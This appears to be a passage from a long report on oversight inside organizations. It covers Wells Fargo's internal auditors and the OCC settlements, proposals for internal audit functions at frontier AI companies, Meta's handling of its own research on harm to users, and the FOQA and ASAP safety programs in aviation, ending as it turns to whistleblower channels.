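Both men appealed to a federal court. In April 2025 the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, and the settlements included orders governing their future conduct (OCC, 2025). Russ Anderson had received a $10 million fine and a ban from banking in January. She settled on October 22 and paid nothing, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). Hers was the last of the OCC's cases against 11 former executives, eight of whom had settled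 earlier for a total of about $43 million.

The three executives and their lawyers present the settlements as vindication. The retired judge suspects that the OCC expected to lose on appeal because the Supreme Court had restricted the use of agencies' in-house courts in 2024. That fear would have been reasonable, but the OCC could still have won. In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the OCC's in-house proceedings in another case (Orrick, *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action*, 2025). According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a second appeals court upheld similar powers for another bank regulator in August 2026 but described the question as close. Julian expected to win on what he called a technicality before any court considered his conduct. The settlements therefore provide little evidence about whether the auditors were at fault.

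These consequences matter for the next auditor who has to decide whether to speak up. Wells Fargo's insurance paid the legal bills, and the final fines came almost nine years after the scandal broke. Julian did lose his job, and he says Wells Fargo forced him out at 58. But an auditor who stays quiet can reasonably expect any fine to come late and possibly to be small.

### What makes an auditor independent

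An internal auditor works for the organization he audits, so his independence depends on who has power over him. The usual safeguard is to have him report to the board or its audit committee, which approves his audit plan. The board also needs to control his budget, because an executive who dislikes an audit could otherwise deny him the staff to do it. For the same reason, the board should set his pay and decide whether to dismiss him. He also needs access to any record or employee without asking the managers he is checking.

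Julian reported to the chair of the audit committee, although he also reported to the chief executive on administrative matters. He had unrestricted access to the bank's records and staff, and his department's charter covered fraud and whether pay schemes encouraged good behavior. The charges against the auditors don't allege that anyone ordered them to leave sales practices out of their work. In May 2015 a lawyer at the bank wrote that Julian was "under significant pressure from the audit committee and the regulators" to take a leading role on the issue.

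The auditors had no personal reason to find the problem. Julian and McLinko received yearly bonuses that depended partly on the bank's financial performance, and the retail division earned more than half of the company's profits. Julian also sat with Tolstedt on the committee of the bank's most senior executives. From 2014 to 2016 the bank used audit results when it reviewed executives' pay, and each year it recommended no reduction in Tolstedt's pay for sales practices. A bad audit could have reduced her pay and, if it led the bank to drop the sales goals, the auditors' own bonuses.

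In Tirole's terms, the supervisor stood to lose by reporting, even if nobody offered him a bribe. There is no proof that bonuses influenced either man. They may have believed what the division told them, as McLinko's compliments to Tolstedt suggest. But a bank can cheaply remove the financial motive by paying its auditors a salary that doesn't depend on profits.

It could also require auditors to tell the audit committee whenever they drop a major risk from a planned audit, and why. The committee would then have heard about the October 2015 change when it happened. Such a rule works whether an auditor is dishonest, friendly with the people he audits, or busy.

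### Internal audit at AI companies

AI companies have mostly relied on outsiders to test particular models for dangerous abilities. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how developers of the most advanced models could also check the rest of their organizations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives these developers a reason to do so. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage severe risks effectively, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment.

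They would first have to decide what to audit. Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and can delay a release, and the results go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors can also check security, logging and incident response. These change more slowly, but checking them doesn't reveal how dangerous the model is.

Auditing governance means checking who can approve a release and whether leaders follow the company's safety rules. It is the cheapest kind of audit, and its findings stay valid the longest. However, a company with good procedures can still have bad practices. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known vulnerabilities before hackers exploited them in 2017. Governance audits are also the most likely to implicate senior leaders, so a company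 has the most reason to leave them out of the plan.

Choosing an auditor involves a trade-off between security and credibility. Employees can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but the public may not trust the company to audit itself. Employees who come from the safety team may also audit controls they designed, unless the company makes them wait before auditing. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about how the company works and may want to sell it other services.

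Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. A company can also change how much of its auditing it outsources over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

Banks typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. The leading AI companies release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. Auditing everything each quarter would take much of the safety staff's time. A company could instead audit governance yearly, examine fast-changing risks more often, and follow any incident with a quick review lasting six to eight weeks.

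Access is harder to settle, because an auditor who can read code, logs and internal test results will find more but could also leak them. The company could let only the chief auditor see the most sensitive material and give outside specialists written answers. That would protect secrets but weaken the audit, since the specialists would depend on what the company told them. Wells Fargo's directors also depended on what the company told them when they read the memo of May 2015.

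The paper describes a function that companies could build. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about AI companies' overall governance, internal controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks.

They recommend a direct line to the board, separation from the product and safety teams, and insulation from incentives tied to developing or releasing models. Internal audit at Wells Fargo had a direct line to the board but no comparable insulation from incentives. An AI company may also find that insulation difficult to provide if it pays its staff partly in shares, because an auditor who owns shares can lose money when his findings delay a release.

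## Meta's research on harm to its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs researchers to study how its products affect users. Although they don't study staff, their findings can implicate the company's leaders. People who sue over a harmful product usually have to show that the company knew or should have known about the danger. In a suit over deception, it helps to show that executives had read research that contradicted their public statements. A study that finds harm and was emailed to executives can be evidence of both.

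In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", which roughly means feeling unable to control one's use while it harms sleep, work or relationships. They classed 3.1 percent as severe cases and 55 percent as mild ones, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, received the results. But Meta published an estimate that at most 3.1 percent had problematic use of any kind. This account comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for six school districts suing Meta and three other companies.

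A category that includes more than half of all users is probably too broad to be useful, so Meta had some reason to focus on the severe cases. But it's hard to see why it called its published estimate of those cases an upper bound. In 2019 its researchers surveyed 42,000 people in several countries with revised questions and estimated problematic use at 12.5 percent, a result Meta never published. Without the internal numbers, the published estimate would have looked like an honest attempt to measure the problem.

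The districts' lawyers wrote the brief to win a case, and they often quote one line from a long document. Meta denies the allegations.

### The 2021 leak

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to Congress, regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. The best known were surveys of teenagers. In one of them, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. A slide from another, shown to employees, read "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

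That slide overstated the result. Other research slides gave the narrower finding that 32 percent of teenage girls reported that Instagram made things worse at times when they already disliked their bodies. Meta released the presentations with notes stressing such limits, which the researchers resented. According to the school districts' brief, one said the company was "throwing us under the bus", and the researcher who wrote the teen survey testified that the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing". Another employee understood why Meta had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally.

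Meta was right that these surveys couldn't establish cause. Teenagers who blame Instagram for their unhappiness may be mistaken, and unhappy teenagers may use it more. An experiment could have at least partly separated these possibilities. Meta had designed one in 2019 but halted it after a pilot.

### Project Mercury

The experiment, known internally as Project Mercury, would have asked randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. Meta hired the survey firm Nielsen to help. The researchers planned to combine surveys with activity logs from the two apps and usage data from people's phones, and to measure well-being, political polarization, news consumption and social interaction. They thought their design was "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

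In the pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off the project, saying internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased participants' answers. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, later said the pilot was flawed because its results reflected what participants expected to feel.

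Participants' expectations are a real problem in this kind of study, because people know whether they have quit Facebook and no placebo is possible. Someone who has read that Facebook is depressing may report feeling better after a week without it. But Meta's researchers could have foreseen this when they designed the study. They could also have asked participants beforehand what they expected, and checked whether only those who expected to feel better did.

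Some staff doubted the explanation at the time. Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible to claim" that the whole effect came from media coverage. Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". A third asked whether Meta would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes if the results were bad and leaked after Meta didn't publish them.

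That comparison is too strong in one respect, because Meta did not prevent the public from learning the answer. In the fall of 2020 it worked with outside academics on a much larger experiment that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the US election. It would not have taken part if it had been determined never to learn the answer. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that mood improved by about 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. These effects are small, and the participants were adults, so the results are weak evidence about teenagers.

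The halted study was more damaging as evidence of what Meta knew. In December 2020, senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. Meta answered "No", and gave the same answer about anxiety. The school districts' lawyers call this lying to Congress. The pilot alone doesn't prove that, since nothing in the brief indicates that the pilot looked at teenage girls separately. But a 2019 presentation had reported that young people "openly attribute" their increased anxiety and depression to Instagram. Even if "No" was defensible as an answer about correlations, it left the senators believing that Meta knew less than it did.

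### Lawyers and the research on virtual reality

In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality after the 2021 leak. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn alleged that a manager had ordered the deletion of interview material in which a German teenager described adults making sexual approaches to his younger brother in virtual reality.

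Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law requires it to delete data collected about children under 13 without a parent's consent. That law could justify erasing a recording, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from noting, without names, that a child had met adults like this.

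Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its confidential requests for legal advice, and the lawyers' answers, out of court, so these conversations are usually hard to examine. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a survey result by copying a lawyer on the email. But if a lawyer persuades a researcher not to ask a question, there is no result to disclose, and the privilege may hide why the question wasn't asked.

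Courts disagree about whether attorney-client privilege protects Meta. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the city's attorney general could use documents in which lawyers advised staff to change research on teenagers. The lawyers told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of studies, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which ends the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Her ruling did not address whether Meta followed the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

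In January 2026 a federal judge in California found that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's ruling. This was a limited endorsement, because the court held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", in the words of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had supported Meta's appeal.

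Companies have honest reasons to want a lawyer to read their research. An employee who writes that a product is "illegal" may be wrong about the law, and a jury may remember the word anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide from an association of corporate lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell", presumably to show that such advice is routine. It makes sense to protect advice about wording, but advice to leave out a finding deserves much less protection because it changes what the company's own decision-makers learn.

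### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, let outsiders see which public posts were getting the most likes, comments and shares. Journalists and researchers used it to trace false stories. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, used it to post daily lists of the best-performing links, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook objected, correctly, that likes and shares don't show how many people saw a post. It broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, later stopped accepting new users, and shut the tool down in August 2024.

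Meta closed CrowdTangle less than three months before the 2024 US election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how often people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access, and most news organizations don't qualify, so fewer people can use it, and many of those who had embarrassed Meta are excluded. The planned closure was one of the European Commission's concerns when it opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

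The leak, the halted study and the closure of CrowdTangle involve different kinds of information. Only internal research could show what executives knew. But reporters could use CrowdTangle without asking Meta for permission to study a particular subject, and a closed tool produces no alarming findings for a whistleblower to leak.

### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

A Los Angeles jury found Meta to blame in a case about addiction among young users, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The privacy group EPIC reported that a New Mexico case ended in August with a judgment of nearly $1 billion against the company. EPIC also said that state attorneys general had relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications in a larger case later that month.

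The states' trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18. According to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, former Meta child safety leader Arturo Béjar testified that internal studies had found young users were exposed to harmful experiences much more often than Meta publicly acknowledged. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement still needed court approval.

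About $12 billion of this is guaranteed, and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Even the full amount, spread over ten years, equals only about 1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue a year. The deal doesn't cover thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts. Meta has since settled some of those, including one with a teenager mid-trial, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported in October.

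It isn't possible to say how much of this money Meta owes because of its research. The states also had former employees as witnesses and alleged that Meta had illegally collected data from children under 13, a claim that does not depend on studies of mental health.

### Does disclosure discourage research?

If internal studies do a company this much harm, its rivals may conclude that they shouldn't run any. In a 2021 email unsealed in the New Mexico case, Zuckerberg wrote that recent events had led him to consider changing how Meta researched social issues, and he contrasted its approach with Apple's, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*. Executives discussed centralizing the sensitive work, outsourcing it or disbanding some teams, and favored centralizing it.

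The school districts' brief shows roughly how much a company's own research can add to the case against it. Its section on what Meta knew about harm takes up about 12 pages, compared with seven for TikTok, six for Snap and three for YouTube. Meta may simply have done more harm, or owned more of the apps at issue, but a company with fewer studies probably also gives its opponents less to quote. The districts still sued all four companies, and accused Snap of "willful blindness". Avoiding research reduces a company's legal risk but doesn't eliminate it, because liability can also depend on what the company *should* have known.

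Meta appears to have kept studying harm after 2021. The school districts' brief describes a 2022 survey of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians and two 2023 studies, one that surveyed 60,000 users in 12 countries and one that followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results from the study of teenagers, 28 percent reported trouble controlling their use of Instagram. That study began only after a "senior leadership-level legal escalation", and an employee objected to its catchy acronym because it would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". According to the brief, Meta has never disclosed the results of either 2023 study.

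So Meta seems to have kept researching under closer legal control, and published little of what it found. Fear of another leak probably contributed, but Meta was reluctant even before Haugen's disclosures in 2021. In 2019 an executive asked for 24 staff to study and reduce loneliness and compulsive use, and was told a week later that the project was "not funded", according to The New York Times' *How Mark Zuckerberg's Meta Failed Children on Safety*. Project Mercury also stopped before the disclosures. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many such studies Meta or its rivals ran before and after 2021. Court records are a poor substitute, because they can't contain studies that a company decided not to run.

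One response is to legally require every large platform to study harm to its users. Meta would then no longer be at a disadvantage for having done this research, and a rival with no studies would be breaking the law. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something similar. The largest platforms must assess risks every year, including risks to children and to mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit.

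Such a duty removes the advantage of not looking for harm, but a company still benefits if its research finds none. It could survey too few people to detect an effect, or study only adults. For years, factories in Gujarat complied with a duty to be audited while the auditors they chose made up numbers. For the duty to work, outsiders must therefore choose the questions and be able to publish the answers.

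Meta's settlement allows some outside oversight. An independent auditor will have access to staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to the states. However, the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see them. Meta also says the settlement will establish an independent research foundation and that it will share consenting users' data with the foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. This could produce public findings that don't depend on Meta's lawyers, but teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't, perhaps especially from those hiding how much they use the apps.

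Lawmakers could also bar people from using mandatory studies in damages suits, while still letting regulators act on them. Companies would then have less reason to design weak studies. But injured users would lose some of their best evidence, and Meta made its largest concessions only after the states took that kind of evidence to trial.

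## Flight data monitoring in airlines

Many American airlines voluntarily run a program called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), in which recorders log how pilots handle the aircraft on every flight and software searches the data for deviations. Pilots' unions help run the program, although police unions have fought software that analyzes their members' work. The pilots' unions cooperate because there are strict limits on how the findings can be used.

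### From a bad landing approach to a training session

Suppose an airliner comes in to land descending at 1,400 feet per minute, and the airline's limit is 1,000. Pilots call this an unstable approach, and it can end in a hard landing or with the plane running off the runway. Maintenance staff typically collect the recorded data every three to 20 days, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guide for airlines from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Software hides the crew's identity and flags the steep descent.

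When an event is flagged in the flight data, a monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives checks whether it was real. A faulty sensor or a harmless maneuver, such as switching to a parallel runway, can also trigger a flag. If the flag is valid, the team looks for a pattern across flights, because pooled data have been more useful than single flights for finding root causes. For example, if many crews come in steeply at the same airport, air traffic controllers may be keeping planes too high for too long. The airline can raise this with the controllers or change its own procedure.

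If a flight stands out in the data, the monitoring team may want to hear from the crew. Only a *gatekeeper*, usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, can link the data to a particular flight or pilot, and only for a limited time. Nobody can follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. The flight's captain might explain, for example, that a late runway change left the plane too high and that the crew had never practiced recovering from that. The airline can then add the maneuver to its simulator training.

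The FAA has promised not to use FOQA data to punish anyone, except for "criminal or deliberate acts". If the captain admitted that he dived steeply to show off, he would lose this protection. The case is harder for a captain who noticed that the approach was unstable but continued because circling round would have made the flight late. His choice was deliberate, but he didn't want to endanger anyone, and the FAA's rule doesn't define "deliberate".

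The recorder could produce the same data in all three cases. The crew's explanation would distinguish them, but the crew gives it to a gatekeeper from their own union. The FAA doesn't receive data from individual flights, so it would probably learn about the show-off only if someone at the airline told it. The exception for deliberate acts is therefore likely to have less effect than its wording suggests.

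### Why pilots agreed

Many people in the industry distrusted the program at first. AVweb's *FOQA* describes fears that the FAA would use the data to punish pilots or airlines, that the public would get it through freedom-of-information requests, and that lawyers would demand it in civil suits.

The FAA started a trial flight data monitoring program in 1995. Airlines and pilots' associations came to endorse it but said they would stop taking part unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations. In 2000 Congress told the agency to propose such a rule. The FAA's first draft banned "punitive" use of the data but kept the right to use it for "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, saying the clause "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness" of any such program.

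The FAA gave way in its final rule, 14 CFR 13.401, which bars it from using data from an approved program in any enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must send the FAA summary statistics and report every corrective action it takes. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to fix a safety problem that the data reveal. It can also still punish violations it discovers in other ways, such as those its own inspectors observe. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), 12 of the 30 airlines and other operators that the agency considered candidates had programs at the time.

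A separate regulation, Part 193, lets the FAA protect safety information from public disclosure when airlines provide it voluntarily. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information* (2003) extended this protection to FOQA. This protection also has exceptions, including one for criminal investigations.

These rules restrain the FAA but not the airline. A pilot's protection from his employer comes from the union's agreement with the airline and from the gatekeeper. This protection may be the most important part of the design, because managers who don't know who flew the plane can't discipline him, so he needs to trust them much less.

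### Programs that rely on confession

Flight data show what an aircraft did but not why, so the FAA also supports two programs in which people report their own mistakes.

The older program is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA and NASA set up in 1975. The FAA provides most of the money, but NASA receives the reports, removes the names and puts them in a public database. Under a regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA promises not to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

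Reporting can also save a pilot from a penalty when the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension under these conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also send the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. Pilots therefore often have to decide before they know whether anyone noticed, which gives them a reason to report even violations that may have gone undetected.

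Airlines run the other program, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994. An employee reports to the airline, and a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If the committee accepts the report, training or other corrective action replaces punishment by the FAA or the airline. The program excludes reports involving apparent crimes, alcohol, drugs, intentional falsification or "intentional disregard for safety".

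Committees have had trouble interpreting the phrase "intentional disregard". In January 2006, two pilots in El Paso ran up an engine while a contract mechanic was looking for an oil leak, and he was killed. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. An FAA inspector thought that intentional disregard had contributed to the death and complained. His complaint led to an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009).

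The auditors learned that the FAA's member of the committee had flown for the same airline. He later passed confidential information about the complaint to the airline. That is a bad conflict of interest, but the committee could still have been right about the pilots. Federal accident investigators blamed the airline's poor training of contract mechanics, among other things. The pilots received letters of warning, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty for the airline.

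The auditors recommended that the program exclude accidents, as NASA's does, because the authorities investigate accidents anyway. That seems right. Promising not to punish people makes sense when it brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, but in El Paso the authorities would have investigated whether or not the pilots came forward.

### The breakdowns of 2006 to 2008

Four airlines lost their Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) for pilots within about two years. Delta's ended in December 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. Each program expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). All three parties said they supported the programs, but the airlines and unions disagreed about when an airline could penalize a pilot who had admitted a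 mistake.

NBC DFW reported in 2008 that the union at American Airlines had accused the company of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. Part of the wider dispute was over what counts as punishment. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, told the government's auditors that many pilots considered extra simulator training or flight tests punitive. An airline could reasonably reply that a pilot who keeps making the same mistake needs more training, even if he considers it punitive.

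Airlines and pilots also disagreed about whether a pilot who reported an error could be disciplined using evidence from another source. If a pilot reports flying at the wrong altitude and a controller complains to the airline about the same flight, the airline may think it can discipline him based on the complaint. The pilot may feel that he gained nothing by reporting, and wonder whether his report made the airline take the complaint more seriously. FOQA seems less prone to this problem because managers usually don't know whose data they are looking at, whereas an ASAP committee has to know who filed a report before it can arrange that pilot's training.

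In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed after trying to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. A federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, reasoning that Congress could have made them confidential but never had. The U.S. Code now restricts what the FAA may release to the public from ASAP and FOQA, but an airline might still have to give reports to a court.

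Delta and its pilots agreed on a revised program in January 2009, and US Airways had restored its own by May. But AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reported that the mechanics' union at Comair had pulled out of the mechanics' version of the program that year, and that a union leader said the union no longer had "any faith" that anyone would run it according to the regulations.

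William Voss, who ran the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the two-year renewals because they made the programs too easy to derail. ALPA's safety chairman, Rory Kay, disagreed, because new managers have to earn the pilots' trust again. Voss was right that the renewals could easily fail, but without them a union would lose its best way to make an airline keep its promises. A permanent program would also do little good if pilots stopped submitting reports.

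### How much safer it makes flying

The evidence that any of these programs prevents accidents is weak. The FAA concluded from its trial that FOQA "can significantly enhance" safety and training, and a 2008 independent review of the agency found unanimous support for voluntary reporting among the industry representatives and regulators it interviewed. But these people ran the programs or benefited from the protection, and their support doesn't show that accidents fell.

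The Flight Safety Foundation and others, who were campaigning for legal protection, forecast that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The forecast concerns how much information people provide, and more information doesn't necessarily make flying safer.

A good study of whether FOQA prevents crashes would be hard to do. Airline crashes are so rare that even a large reduction could take years to show up. Nearly all early adopters of FOQA were major airlines, which probably also differed from other airlines in training and equipment. Researchers could instead compare something more common, such as the share of approaches that are too steep, before and after an airline changes its training. Airlines have the data to do this, but outsiders can't easily check their results.

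Government auditors wanted to know how often committees in the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) had accepted reports of accidents, but confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the airlines' records, and the FAA had no national data. The FAA's quarterly reports usually included the number of submissions but not what they were about.

The auditors noticed that the same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude, came up quarter after quarter with the same proposed fixes. They took this as a sign that a program was ineffective. It might be, but a large airline will have some altitude errors every quarter, however good its program. Without knowing how many flights there were and how willing pilots were to report, nobody could tell whether the errors were becoming less common.

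The case for flight data monitoring programs rests mostly on a plausible mechanism. An airline that knows its crews keep coming in too steeply at one airport can act before there is a crash. That's a good reason to have a program, but it doesn't show how many crashes these programs have prevented.

### Cockpit cameras

Pilots who accept flight data monitoring have opposed cockpit video recorders for more than 20 years. In April 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, recommended cockpit cameras for airliners. Its letter cited five investigations that had lacked information about what happened in the cockpit. One was into EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 and killed 217 people. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but Egypt's aviation authority strongly disagreed.

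The unions' case has changed little since a hearing in 2004, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. ALPA argues that better flight data would help investigators more than video, which they may misinterpret. It also fears that video will end up on television, in court or in a disciplinary hearing. News programs had already broadcast cockpit audio after a Delta crash in 1988, in which the crew chatted about irrelevant things. Congress later restricted such releases, but in 2000 *Dateline NBC* broadcast a recording from an American Airlines crash in Colombia.

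Some evidence supports the unions' doubts about usefulness. Rosenkrans (2007) reported that Britain's aviation regulator got mixed results when it tested cockpit image recorders, and that the cameras were less effective than some investigators had suggested. But video can settle some questions that other recorders can't. A camera in an Australian helicopter that broke up in 2023 helped investigators work out how the pilot's actions and the helicopter's design had both contributed. It also showed the pilot using a phone and eating, presumably the kind of footage that airline pilots don't want their employers to see.

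The debate revived after June 12, 2025, when an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff, killing 260 people. According to the preliminary report, the engines' fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he didn't. A camera might have shown whose hand moved the switches, though not necessarily why. In September 2026 the Indian investigators were still drafting their final report, and a pilots' federation wanted a say in an independent review of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Federation of Indian Pilots seeks say on independent review of AI-171 crash* (2026).

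Willie Walsh, the head of the airlines' international association and a former pilot, said after the crash that there was a strong argument for cockpit cameras. A spokesman for the pilots' union at American Airlines replied that investigators already have enough data to determine the cause of an accident. Catchpole (2025), in *Would cockpit video recorders help plane crash investigators*, also quoted John Cox, a former ALPA safety official, who could "see an argument" for cameras if confidentiality were certain worldwide. The international pilots' federation had "absolutely no doubt" that nobody could ensure confidentiality.

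Cox's position does better on the safeguard test than the federation's, which no safeguard seems able to satisfy. But the unions have good reasons to doubt these particular safeguards. An airline can remove the names from flight data and combine thousands of flights, but a video shows the pilots' faces. After a crash everyone knows who was flying, so a gatekeeper can't hide the pilots' identities. A US law also can't bind a foreign prosecutor or television station.

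For years the FAA told the NTSB that it had no compelling evidence that cameras were necessary. In 2020 it started citing privacy and security instead. A 2023 House bill would have required video recorders on airliners, but the requirement was removed within about a month. The Air Current credits the pilots' unions with blocking such efforts in Congress. The law that passed in 2024 required longer sound recordings, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extended them from two hours to 25 on new aircraft. The FAA's Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee, whose remit included cameras, submitted its final report on August 29, 2025, but US airliners are still not required to have cameras.

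Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) has also recommended cameras. The country's regulator answered in 2005 that any new rule would depend on internationally harmonized requirements (TSB, 2026). If every country waits for the others, a union that blocks cameras in one large country may delay them elsewhere.

Some helicopter makers have installed cameras themselves. Airbus made a cockpit recorder standard on one of its models in 2010, and Robinson introduced recorders in 2021. Many pilots of small aircraft don't belong to a union, so these companies faced little organized opposition. This suggests that bargaining power, as well as the quality of the arguments, has kept cameras out of airliners.

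### When the wrongdoing is deliberate

Limits on how monitoring data can be used suit flying because most of the findings concern mistakes. A pilot who comes in too steeply gains nothing from it and puts himself in danger, so he has his own reasons to want the airline to fix the problem, and training can help him. A bank employee who opens fake accounts, by contrast, already knows that he shouldn't, so training won't help much, and a promise not to punish him removes much of his reason to stop.

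Aviation has deliberate wrongdoing too. Aviation Week's *It Is Time For Cameras In The Cockpit* bases its case for cameras on three suspected pilot suicides, including the Germanwings crash of 2015. Punishment can't deter a pilot who intends to die, but investigators still need to know what happened. FOQA isn't designed for such cases, because analysts use it to find trends across many flights and rely on the crew's cooperation to explain them.

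The anonymous statistics would probably work well elsewhere, although removing names doesn't remove every reason to resist. At Wells Fargo, a monthly count of employees who showed signs of opening fake accounts, sent straight to the directors without names, would have revealed to the directors that the problem was widespread. Branch staff would have had little to fear from the count, but their executives would have had more, because a large number would have discredited the sales goals.

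The gatekeeper is riskier to copy, because he might collude with a colleague who has committed a serious offense. This matters less in flying, where an honest mistake stays in the airline's statistics even if the gatekeeper hides the pilot's name. With fraud or violence, hiding the name lets the offender continue. An organization could require the gatekeeper to refer certain cases to an outsider, and have someone else check a random sample of the rest.

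Defining those cases by what a person did rather than what he intended would help. ASAP's exclusions for alcohol and falsified records are fairly easy to apply, because a committee can check a blood test or compare a record with the facts. To apply the exclusion for "intentional disregard for safety", the committee has to judge someone's state of mind, often with only his own account to go on. A bank could likewise exclude forged signatures from an amnesty without deciding whether the employee meant to harm the customer. Staff would then know before reporting which admissions could get them fired, though some would keep quiet about those.

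## Whistleblower channels in finance and in AI companies

Whistleblowers report other people, often their superiors and often for deliberate acts, whereas pilots in aviation's reporting programs mostly report their own honest mistakes. An employee who discovers wrongdoing can use an internal channel, such as a compliance department's hotline, or go to an outside authority, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

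Companies have stronger reasons to set up a hotline than to make it work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires public companies in the United States to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. Courts can also reduce the fine for a company that had an effective compliance program, including a hotline, at the time of the offense. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, put the possible reduction at up to 95 percent.

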